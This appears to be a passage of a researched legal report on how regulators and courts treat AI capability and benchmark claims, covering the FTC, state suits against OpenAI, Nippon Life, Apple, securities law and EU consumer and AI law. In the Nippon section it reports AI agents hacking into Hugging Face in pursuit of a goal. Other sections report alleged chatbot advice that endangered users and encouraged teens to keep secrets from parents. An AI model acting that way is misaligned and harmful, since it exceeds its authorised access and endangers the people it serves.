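Companies can also face a challenge from within the advertising industry, where the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews whether national advertising is truthful. The NAD hears complaints from competitors and opens some cases itself, including one on Microsoft's advertising for its AI assistant Copilot. It published its decision in that case in June 2025.

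Microsoft used a survey to advertise that 67%, 70% and 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 10 weeks and more than 10 weeks, respectively. The National Advertising Division (NAD) accepted that the survey showed people felt more productive, but found that it did not adequately support the message that they were more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed that its wording implied anything unsupported, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

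Microsoft's argument has some merit, because the claim did contain the words "say they are". But few people would care how productive other users feel unless that feeling reflected real productivity, and it can be a poor indicator. In a METR experiment with early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well have changed the result, but people's impressions would still be an unreliable measurement. The rise from 67% to 75% could also have happened without anyone changing their opinion. If people who found Copilot useless stopped using it, the remaining users would be happier on average.

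NAD also objected to Microsoft's use of the name Copilot for products that worked differently. Customers might not realise that one version, Business Chat, needed manual steps to do things that Copilot did directly inside programs such as Word. As with chatbots and APIs, evidence about one version was being used to support claims about another.

Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that NAD's recurring concerns include productivity claims based on user perceptions, as well as demonstrations that show performance the AI can't consistently deliver. NAD's decisions don't have the force of law, and the FTC can act against a claim that NAD approved or decline to act against one that it rejected.

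### FTC policy in 2026

The FTC has brought cases over exaggerated AI claims under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 13 by August 2026. Fleischaker notes that many recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, which must meet the same standards as claims made to consumers. This matters to AI developers because much of their revenue comes from business customers. The FTC has also revived an older theory under which a company can be liable for giving another firm the means to deceive, such as sales materials. A developer that gives its resellers misleading benchmark slides could therefore be responsible for what they tell customers.

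In December 2025 the FTC set aside one of its AI orders, against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC had alleged in 2024 that this helped people post fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, arguing that the FTC should not penalise a developer because others could misuse a tool with many purposes. The case concerned what the tool could do, not what Rytr had said about it, so the withdrawal does little to protect a company that overstates its product's accuracy.

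In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December. The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, directly and indirectly, that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers reasonably expect no hidden objectives. A company that steers its system towards undisclosed ideological or other goals may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Inside Privacy (2026) adds that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern, and that a clear disclosure outside the small print could reduce the risk.

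Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they have promised. On this theory, advertising a score on a test of factual accuracy could help show that a company made a broader promise to pursue accuracy.

The proposal drew objections from groups that often disagree with each other:

- Sayyed (2026) argues that the idea of an implied promise goes beyond the 1983 policy on deception. Sayyed supports the exception for hallucinations, but thinks that allowing companies to avoid deception by disclosure undermines the FTC's claim to override state laws. Presumably a company could then obey the state law and disclose that it was doing so.
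- Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer, on the grounds that they had promised readers the truth.
- In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), the litigator Zac Morgan warns against turning the agency into a "Federal Truth Commission".
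- Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer.

Public Knowledge and its allies also argue that accuracy is a clear idea for a tool that classifies medical images, whose answers people can check, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole. Developers make nearly the same point when they decline to warrant accuracy in general. This argument weakens the case for an implied promise of "the best output". But Public Knowledge and its allies accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' marketing claims, so their objection would not affect the Workado and IntelliVision cases.

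The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force. Its Federal Register entry listed no effective date at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final policy statement would not create new law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case it brought.

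The FTC has also begun to look at the largest developers. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent both companies civil demands for documents, mainly about security incidents and safeguards. One unnamed source told Curi that the demands also ask for marketing materials. Such demands are a step in an investigation and don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

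Workado, DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Pieces are small compared with these two companies, and most were easier to bring a case against. DoNotPay had no relevant test, Workado had tested the wrong kind of text, and IntelliVision's own results contradicted its advertising. A leading developer has usually run a real test, reported the score correctly and disclosed some of the setup, so a case over its scores would more likely depend on what the advertisement implied. Marketing documents could be important in such a case, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended to convey it, and infers that an intended implied claim is material. An internal plan to make customers see an exam score as proof that the product can replace a professional could save the FTC from running a survey.

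## What have courts been asked to decide about claims of expert ability?

Some of OpenAI's claims about expert ability have reached American courts. Florida's attorney general has quoted a benchmark result as evidence of deception, and an insurance company cited GPT-4's bar exam score in its complaint. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and OpenAI's claims often matter less to the legal argument than press coverage suggests.

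### Florida and the data science benchmark

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation. Most of the allegations concern children, suicide and violence, but the Florida Attorney General's Office also argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable when it was not.

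Much of the marketing the state cites contains no score. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and another showed it helping to run a family tamale business. Some social media posts suggested using it to manage one's health. The state also cites two claims about expert ability. OpenAI wrote that on realistic data science tasks, ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin", and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

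The first quotation comes from OpenAI's July 2025 post introducing ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and run software by itself. Florida's quotation omits the start of OpenAI's sentence, which names DSBench, a benchmark for AI systems that analyse data. DSBench contains 466 data analysis tasks and 74 modelling tasks, taken from financial modelling contests and competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored about 90% on the analysis tasks, compared with 64% for people, and about 86% on the modelling tasks, compared with 65% for people.

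Those results support the claim "surpasses human performance" on DSBench. They are weaker evidence of the ability to do a data analyst's job, because a contest supplies clean instructions and a definite way to win, while an analyst often has to find out what the manager wants and whether the data can be trusted. The state made OpenAI's claim look broader than it was by cutting the name of the test, though OpenAI contributed to that impression by calling the tasks "realistic".

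Against this marketing, the state sets studies and examples of errors. The most prominent is a study by public broadcasters that found problems in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. That figure is an average for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged

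$$\frac{4 \times 45\% - 76\%}{3} \approx 35\%$$

The broadcasters also counted poor sourcing as a problem. They found major inaccuracies in 20% of the answers.

Florida also cites a newspaper's review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and quotes some wild claims from it, but a few quotations don't give an error rate. It also describes courts fining lawyers $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 for filing documents with invented cases. These fines show that ChatGPT's mistakes can be costly, although the courts punished the lawyers for not checking.

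Florida's best evidence is Bean's randomised study of medical chatbots, in which participants did the diagnosing and did worse with a chatbot than without one. The state misdescribes the study as showing that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. A more accurate summary would have helped Florida, because OpenAI's advertisements show people using ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that the researchers collected their data in 2024, before it released GPT-5 or ChatGPT agent.

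None of this evidence measures data science. An AI can beat people in a modelling contest and still get the news wrong, so Florida could prove that all of the evidence is accurate without showing that the DSBench claim was false.

The state doesn't have to prove that sentence false, however. Florida's consumer protection law defines deception much as the FTC does, and its courts give great weight to the FTC's interpretation. Florida's stronger argument is about the overall impression the advertisements give. Someone who sees ChatGPT running a farm and reads that it outperforms people may conclude that it rarely makes mistakes, and the state alleges that the advertisements didn't mention that it can be wrong. A survey of people who had seen the advertisements would help the state more than another study of errors.

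The state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, "despite knowing it often provides inaccurate, false, or dangerous information". This part of the deception claim has a logical gap, because a tool that completes four complex tasks out of five can do complex tasks and is also often wrong. Advertising that showed only its successes would mislead people.

OpenAI will probably call Altman's line puffery. The line has some basis in GPQA, a test made up of difficult science questions. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject got about 65% right, and OpenAI reported more than 85% for GPT-5. But a PhD certifies that someone has completed original research, which multiple-choice questions don't test. Whether a reasonable person takes "Ph.D. level experts" as a claim about exam questions, a promise of good advice or a joke is a question of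 fact that the parties can dispute with evidence.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under its law, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so OpenAI's own test results would help the state if they showed high error rates on the tasks in an advertisement.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier thinks the company can't properly regulate its own technology. These requests concern safety, so a judge could grant or refuse them without deciding anything about DSBench or PhDs.

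### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts under its consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

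These suits are mostly about whether OpenAI misled people about safety, as the title *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* (Arizona Attorney General's Office) suggests. The medical allegations come closest to a claim about expert ability. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa cites a suit by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. Florida's complaint describes the same death and names the drugs as Xanax and kratom, a herbal supplement.

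A medical exam score wouldn't rebut such an allegation. An average score can hide rare fatal errors, and a teenager asking how to get high may not mention the facts that an exam question about a drug interaction usually states. If OpenAI cited a high score in its defence, the states could argue that the company knew its model had the information and still failed to give the warning.

OpenAI responded by citing safeguards for teenagers, break reminders and the outside experts who review its policies. It told reporters it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole AI industry. That response also concerns safety more than accuracy.

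EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a private lawsuit from July 2026 in which a man accuses OpenAI of negligence and practising medicine without a licence. He is apparently the Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, who sued in a California court. He says flawed advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but that later conversations dropped that advice and recommended specific drugs.

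### Nippon Life and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam score appears in a suit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon over disability payments, settled in January 2024, and given up further claims. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. According to Nippon, she then showed the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. After ChatGPT answered that he had, she fired her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case.

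The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon alleges that Dela Torre then started a second lawsuit and, with ChatGPT's help, filed 44 motions and other requests in it, plus 14 requests for the court to take notice of particular facts. One filing allegedly cited a case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, that doesn't exist. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois.

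In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) makes three claims. Advertising has little to do with any of them:

| Claim | What Nippon has to show | Use of the bar score |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it | None |
| Abuse of process | Someone misused the courts for an improper purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | Very little |
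| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law, or held itself out as providing legal services, without a licence | Some, if OpenAI used the score to offer legal services |

In one sentence of paragraph 33, Nippon writes that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Exam with 297 but hasn't been admitted to practise law anywhere in the United States. Strictly, the score belongs to GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. Nippon accepts the score and doesn't accuse OpenAI of exaggerating. It argues that passing the exam doesn't give anyone a licence.

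People also need more than a passing exam score to practise law. A law graduate must usually satisfy the bar that they are of good character, and a licensed lawyer owes duties to clients and can lose the licence for breaking them. How much the score should count depends on the purpose of licensing. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes an 1841 Illinois Supreme Court opinion saying that the state's licensing law protected people from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". If the only purpose is to ensure competence, a chatbot with a good record on real legal work has a reasonable claim to an exemption. If licensing also exists so that clients have someone to hold responsible, even a perfect score wouldn't be enough.

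Some commentators have made more of the marketing than Nippon did. One summary of the case, *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, describes the complaint as referring to something OpenAI had "widely publicized", but paragraph 33 doesn't mention publicity. One could reasonably argue that the publicity around GPT-4's score encouraged people like Dela Torre to trust ChatGPT with legal problems, but that would be a different claim, and she would be a more natural plaintiff than Nippon. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, not accuracy or disclaimers. On that view, OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that it could give legal information but not practise law.

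In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's main arguments. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case could deal with any bad arguments. It also argued that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI added that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill".

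The last argument is in tension with GPT-4's launch, when OpenAI advertised a top-10% result on a test of legal knowledge and skill. Kalish accuses the company of trying to have it both ways, since it also told the court that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". OpenAI can partly answer this, because interference with a contract requires knowledge and intent, and a program can answer exam questions correctly without having either in the legal sense. But denying "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" goes well beyond that point, and lawyers in a deception case could cite both the denial and the exam result and ask which one consumers were supposed to believe.

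Nippon replied that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. It also cited OpenAI's description of a different incident, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had said the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach it. Nippon argues that this contradicts the picture of a program that only predicts the next word. The comparison proves little about Dela Torre's conversations, because the agents may have behaved very differently from the chatbot she used. It does show that a developer's descriptions of its systems can be used in a lawsuit about something else.

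The choice of statute may matter more than any of this. An Illinois law from the 1800s bars unlicensed people from practising law, and another from 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the second the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the first. That makes the defence that ChatGPT is not a person more useful than it might have been under the 1917 law.

Nippon also points out that OpenAI changed its policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and alleges that nothing had prohibited it before. OpenAI disputes the allegation, and Karan Singhal, who leads its work on health, wrote within days of the change that the rule was not new. An earlier version of the policy had already ruled out tailored legal advice without review by a qualified professional. Even if the rule was new, American courts generally don't let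 a plaintiff use a later precaution as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from taking precautions. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### Laws against implying a licence

Some legislators have tried to settle parts of this question directly. California already barred unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that suggest they hold a health care licence. Assembly Bill 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also bans any wording, in an advertisement or in the product, that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice when none is. The boards that license each profession enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

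The claim "Scored 90% on a medical licensing exam" probably doesn't break this law, because it reports a test result and doesn't suggest that a human doctor is answering. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Maya" and signs its messages "M.D." very likely does break it. Phrases such as "doctor-level advice" fall between the two, because they could mean either advice as good as a doctor's or advice from someone at a doctor's level. A licensing board could act against such a phrase without having to show that the advice was bad, so a good test score would not be a defence.

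A bill in the New York Senate, S7263, would make the company that runs a chatbot liable if the chatbot gives substantive advice that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, in fields that include medicine and law. Anyone harmed could sue for their losses, and the company couldn't avoid liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Unlike the California law, which depends on what the product appears to be, the bill could create liability even for a chatbot with no title.

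The New York approach would address the problem that small-print warnings do little to change behavior, but it would harm people with no realistic alternative. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, many of whom couldn't have afforded one. A chatbot that refused to discuss their cases would have prevented Dela Torre's 44 motions, but also many reasonable ones. Because the bill applies to both right and wrong advice, it gives companies little reason to improve the advice.

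### Siri features that did not exist

Apple's case is simpler than any of these because the advertised feature wasn't available. In June 2024 Apple announced a more capable version of its assistant Siri that could draw on a user's messages and calendar. In one advertisement, an actor asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café, and Siri supplied it. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September, and in March 2025 Apple postponed the feature. Peter Landsheft, a buyer, sued that month in federal court in California on behalf of other buyers.

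Apple has since agreed to a proposed settlement of $250 million. In a federal class action, a settlement binds the buyers only if the judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate, after giving them a chance to object or opt out. The judge doesn't decide whether Apple broke the law, so the case won't set a precedent about advertising AI.

Apple's website listed a group of AI features under the heading "Available now" and explained in smaller text that some would come later. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the industry body that reviewed Microsoft's Copilot claims, found that this explanation was not clear enough or close enough to the heading, and recommended that Apple change or drop the heading.

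An overstated score is much harder to litigate than a missing feature. Every buyer of the phone lacked the new Siri, which could be shown without statistics. If a tool falls short of its advertised accuracy, most buyers may never notice, and their experiences will vary with what they asked. Their lawyers then have the same trouble proving and pricing the harm as in a warranty claim. The Landsheft settlement is therefore a poor guide to what a false benchmark score would cost, and the Intel and Samsung settlements are better ones.

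### When investors sue

Both phone buyers and a shareholder sued Apple over Siri. In June 2025 the shareholder, Eric Tucker, filed a lawsuit alleging that Apple had no working prototype of the new features when it announced them, and that its share price fell as the truth came out. A shareholder can lose far more than a buyer, who loses part of the price of a phone, if a claim about AI supported the company's value.

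Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against fraud in the sale of shares, investors must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about an important fact, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. An honest mistake in scoring a benchmark wouldn't be enough. Leaving out the test setup might be, if the omission made the published score misleading and the company knew it. Vaguer claims face the same problem as in a consumer case, and judges have disagreed on which statements about AI are specific enough for investors to sue over.

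The rule covers private companies too, but it is easier to use against a listed one. Investors in a private company must normally each show that they relied on the false statement. When shares trade in an efficient market, a court can presume that the price reflected all public statements and that everyone who bought at that price relied on them, so thousands of investors can sue together. Investors have long been able to use this presumption against Google, Meta and Microsoft. They have been able to use it against Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as long as a court accepts that the market for them is efficient.

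Proving that a score caused a loss usually involves comparing the share price with what it would have done anyway. If $r$ is the share's return on the day the truth came out, $r_m$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, the part left to explain is

$$r - \beta\, r_m$$

Suppose a company's shares fall 12%, from $100 to $88, on the day a newspaper reveals that the company's best-known score came from a model it never sold. The market fell 2% that day and the shares' $\beta$ is 1.5, so the market accounts for a fall of 3%, which leaves 9%, or $9 a share. The company would then look for other bad news from the same day that could explain the rest. It could also argue that the price should already have reflected the setup behind the score if a footnote and several news stories had explained it months earlier. Such explanations of GPT-6 Astra's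 harness appeared within days.

Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a stricter rule for the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public. Investors who bought shares in the offering can recover for an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If the registration statement contained a false score and the shares were worth $70 when an investor sued, compensation would start at $13 a share and be reduced by any part of the fall that the company could show had other causes. An investor who still holds shares worth more than $83 has no loss to claim.

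The law also protects some predictions if the company adds meaningful warnings, but not predictions made in connection with an initial public offering. This protection wouldn't normally cover a published benchmark score, which describes a past test, but it could apply to a forecast that the next model will do a lawyer's work.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, settled with two small investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to pick investments, when it did not. As with DoNotPay, the company had no evidence for the capability it claimed, and the regulator didn't need a benchmark to prove this.

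## How do European and British laws treat the same claim?

Suppose a company advertises in Europe that its chatbot, Model X, "scores 90% on a medical licensing exam", and a woman in Milan subscribes for €20 a month. If she has a complaint, she doesn't first have to argue that an online service counts as goods, as an American subscriber would, because the European Union has a contract law for digital services. Other EU laws cover the advertisement, the accuracy of AI in high-risk uses, and injuries that software causes. The United Kingdom kept some of these rules when it left the EU and has replaced others.

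### The score as part of the contract

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), a company that supplies a digital service to consumers must ensure that it matches the contract and meets consumers' reasonable expectations. The directive required EU countries to pass matching national laws, which have applied since January 2022. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give cloud software as an example of a digital service, so a chatbot subscription should qualify.

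To decide what consumers can reasonably expect, a court must consider the company's public statements, particularly its advertising. The score therefore counts even if the contract never mentions it, unless the company can show one of these things:

- It did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known.
- It had corrected the statement before the sale, in the same way it made it or a comparable one.
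- The statement could not have influenced the decision to buy.

American courts disagree about whether a buyer must have seen or relied on a statement before it becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". Under the directive, the company has to prove that the score *could not* have influenced the buyer, which is harder than proving that it did not. For four subscribers to Model X, the likely results are:

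| Subscriber | Does the score count? |
|---|---|
| Subscribed because of the score | Yes |
| Saw the score but would have subscribed anyway | Yes, because it could have influenced the decision |
| Never saw the score | Yes, unless the company can prove this |
| Subscribed before the company published the score | No, or perhaps only from the next renewal |

Statements by companies further up the supply chain also count. A firm that sells a health app built on Model X may be liable for the exam score the model's developer claimed, even if the firm never repeated it. National law determines whether the firm can recover its loss from the developer.

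The subscriber still has to show what the score led her to expect. If Model X really did get 90%, the directive gives her little help when the chatbot misreads her symptoms, unless the rest of the advertising promised sound medical advice. Article 8 also requires a feature to be both normal for services of the same type and something consumers may reasonably expect. If hardly any other chatbot could pass the exam, the company could argue that passing isn't normal. A court might well reject this argument, because it would let companies exaggerate most freely when their claims were most unusual. The subscriber could also argue that the score is part of the contract's description of the service, and that features described there don't have to be normal.

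If the score is false, her case is easier to prove than an American warranty claim. Once a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, the company has to prove that the service was as it should have been. She would need some sign of a fault, such as a news report that a different model earned the score, but she wouldn't have to test the chatbot on hundreds of exam questions herself.

She can then ask the company to fix the service. If it can't or won't, she can cancel, unless the company proves that the shortfall is minor, or take a price reduction. The reduction is in proportion to the lost value:

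$$R = P \left(1 - \frac{V_{\text{delivered}}}{V_{\text{promised}}}\right)$$

If the service would be worth €24 a month as advertised but is worth €18 as delivered, its value is a quarter lower, so she gets back a quarter of her €20, or €5 a month. The American formula would give her €6, because it doesn't depend on the price she paid. National law determines whether she can also claim for losses caused by a wrong answer.

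A company can't remove these rights in its terms of use. A general disclaimer of accuracy would not bind her, though it often works against American subscribers. The company can sell a service that falls short of reasonable expectations only if it tells her specifically which feature falls short and she accepts this expressly and separately. A box beside "This version scored 71%, not the 90% we advertised" might be enough if she ticks it herself.

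The directive also protects free users who provide personal data, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. Training future models on users' conversations probably goes beyond those purposes. Free users can demand a fix or end the contract, but they can't get a price reduction because they paid nothing. The directive doesn't protect business customers, such as clinics, unless their country has extended it to them.

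### The score as advertising

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the nearest European equivalent of section 5 of the FTC Act. It prohibits advertising that is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision such as whether to buy, even if every fact in it is correct. The version in force since September 2026 expressly covers digital services.

Unlike the FTC Act, the directive mentions tests. Companies must not mislead consumers about the "results and material features of tests" on a product. The setup of an AI test should usually count as a material feature, since it can change a score as much as the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's. A company could therefore break the rule by reporting the right score in a way that misleads people about how it got the score.

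The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under Recital 18 this is not a statistical test, so a court can decide how such a person would read "scores 90% on a medical licensing exam" without the surveys that American cases often use. This could help either side, because a judge might think a circumspect person knows that answering exam questions is different from advising patients, or that an exam for doctors naturally suggests a doctor's ability. The directive also allows puffery, which would probably include "a team of PhD-level experts" when the phrase is used on its own.

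Authorities can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Unlike American law, the directive doesn't expressly require the company to have had that evidence before it published the claim. According to EU Monitor, a later amendment gave consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to individual remedies and strengthened the penalties.

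The directive protects only consumers and does not cover material aimed mainly at investors. A developer might argue that it also does not cover a system card written for researchers, but that argument becomes weaker once the developer links to the card from its subscription page.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) also lists test results among the things a court must consider when deciding whether advertising to businesses is misleading. It permits comparisons with competitors only if, among other conditions, they objectively compare relevant and verifiable features. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where they can check them. A company whose launch table uses secret test questions would probably have to publish the setup and let a credible outsider check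 the results.

### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

No European authority seems to have penalised a company over an advertised benchmark score. The closest cases come from Italy, where the competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. They concern what companies tell users about chatbot errors.

AGCM (2025) opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in April 2025 for not telling users clearly enough about hallucinations. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) dates the case to June, when AGCM published the notice in its bulletin after DeepSeek did not respond to the original. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the warning "Generated by AI, for reference only" in English, even to people who wrote in Italian. The company argued that this warning was enough and that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. The service was free, and DeepSeek told AGCM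 that it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the case concerned a weak warning rather than an exaggerated claim.

DeepSeek offered four commitments, which AGCM accepted on 16 December 2025:

- A permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, and a similar one on the sign-up page, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies.
- An extra notice in Italian inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
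- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, which the notices link to.
- Technical work to reduce hallucinations, including stricter filtering of training data and specially written training questions.

AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement. The commitments have no end date, and if DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, AGCM can suspend DeepSeek's business for up to 30 days.

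AGCM considered the new notice effective because of its wording, appearance and link to the terms. It cited no test with users, and the experiments on chatbot warnings give reason to doubt that such notices change behaviour much. The commitment to reduce hallucinations could matter more, but it may be difficult to enforce. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) describes the methods the company will use but gives no current hallucination rate, target or test. With a benchmark that had a fixed setup, AGCM could have measured whether DeepSeek kept its promise.

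The Italian communications authority, AGCom, disputed AGCM's authority over the case. It argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and comes under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. AGCM tested this by asking DeepSeek and Google "Hi, how are you?" in Italian. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and thanked AGCM for asking. AGCM concluded that a chatbot isn't simply a search engine and kept the case.

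AGCM has since closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and a service called NOVA AI, again after accepting commitments. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), NOVA AI agreed to explain that it only gives access to several chatbots and doesn't combine their answers. Customers who don't know which model is answering can't tell which benchmark scores apply.

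### Declared accuracy under the AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used, whether or not it advertises that accuracy. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose but sets no general minimum percentage.

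A good declaration for a tool that grades school essays might read, "Within one mark of two teachers' average on 92% of German essays by 16-year-olds; less accurate on scanned handwriting." A buyer could learn more from this than from a table of benchmark scores published at launch, because it covers the task the tool will do and includes a weakness.

High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to National Law Review, the duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers must make those intended for public authorities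 comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 without ever receiving a declared accuracy figure.

General chatbots mostly fall outside these duties. Model X doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their symptoms. Its classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, which the Act defines to include statements in promotional and sales material. Advertising that Model X "scores 90% on a medical licensing exam" names no medical use, but advertising that it "tells you whether your chest pain is an emergency" does, and could bring it under the rules for medical devices as well as the high-risk duties.

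Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to tell firms that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. Subscribers have no right to that information, and these rules do not require developers to state an expected accuracy for everyday medical questions.

### When someone is hurt

The EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account how the product is presented.

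An exam score is part of that presentation. If Model X told a user with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, as one chatbot in Bean's study did, the user's lawyers could argue that "90% on a medical licensing exam" had raised the level of safety the public could expect. The company's terms of use couldn't exclude its liability. Under the recitals, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

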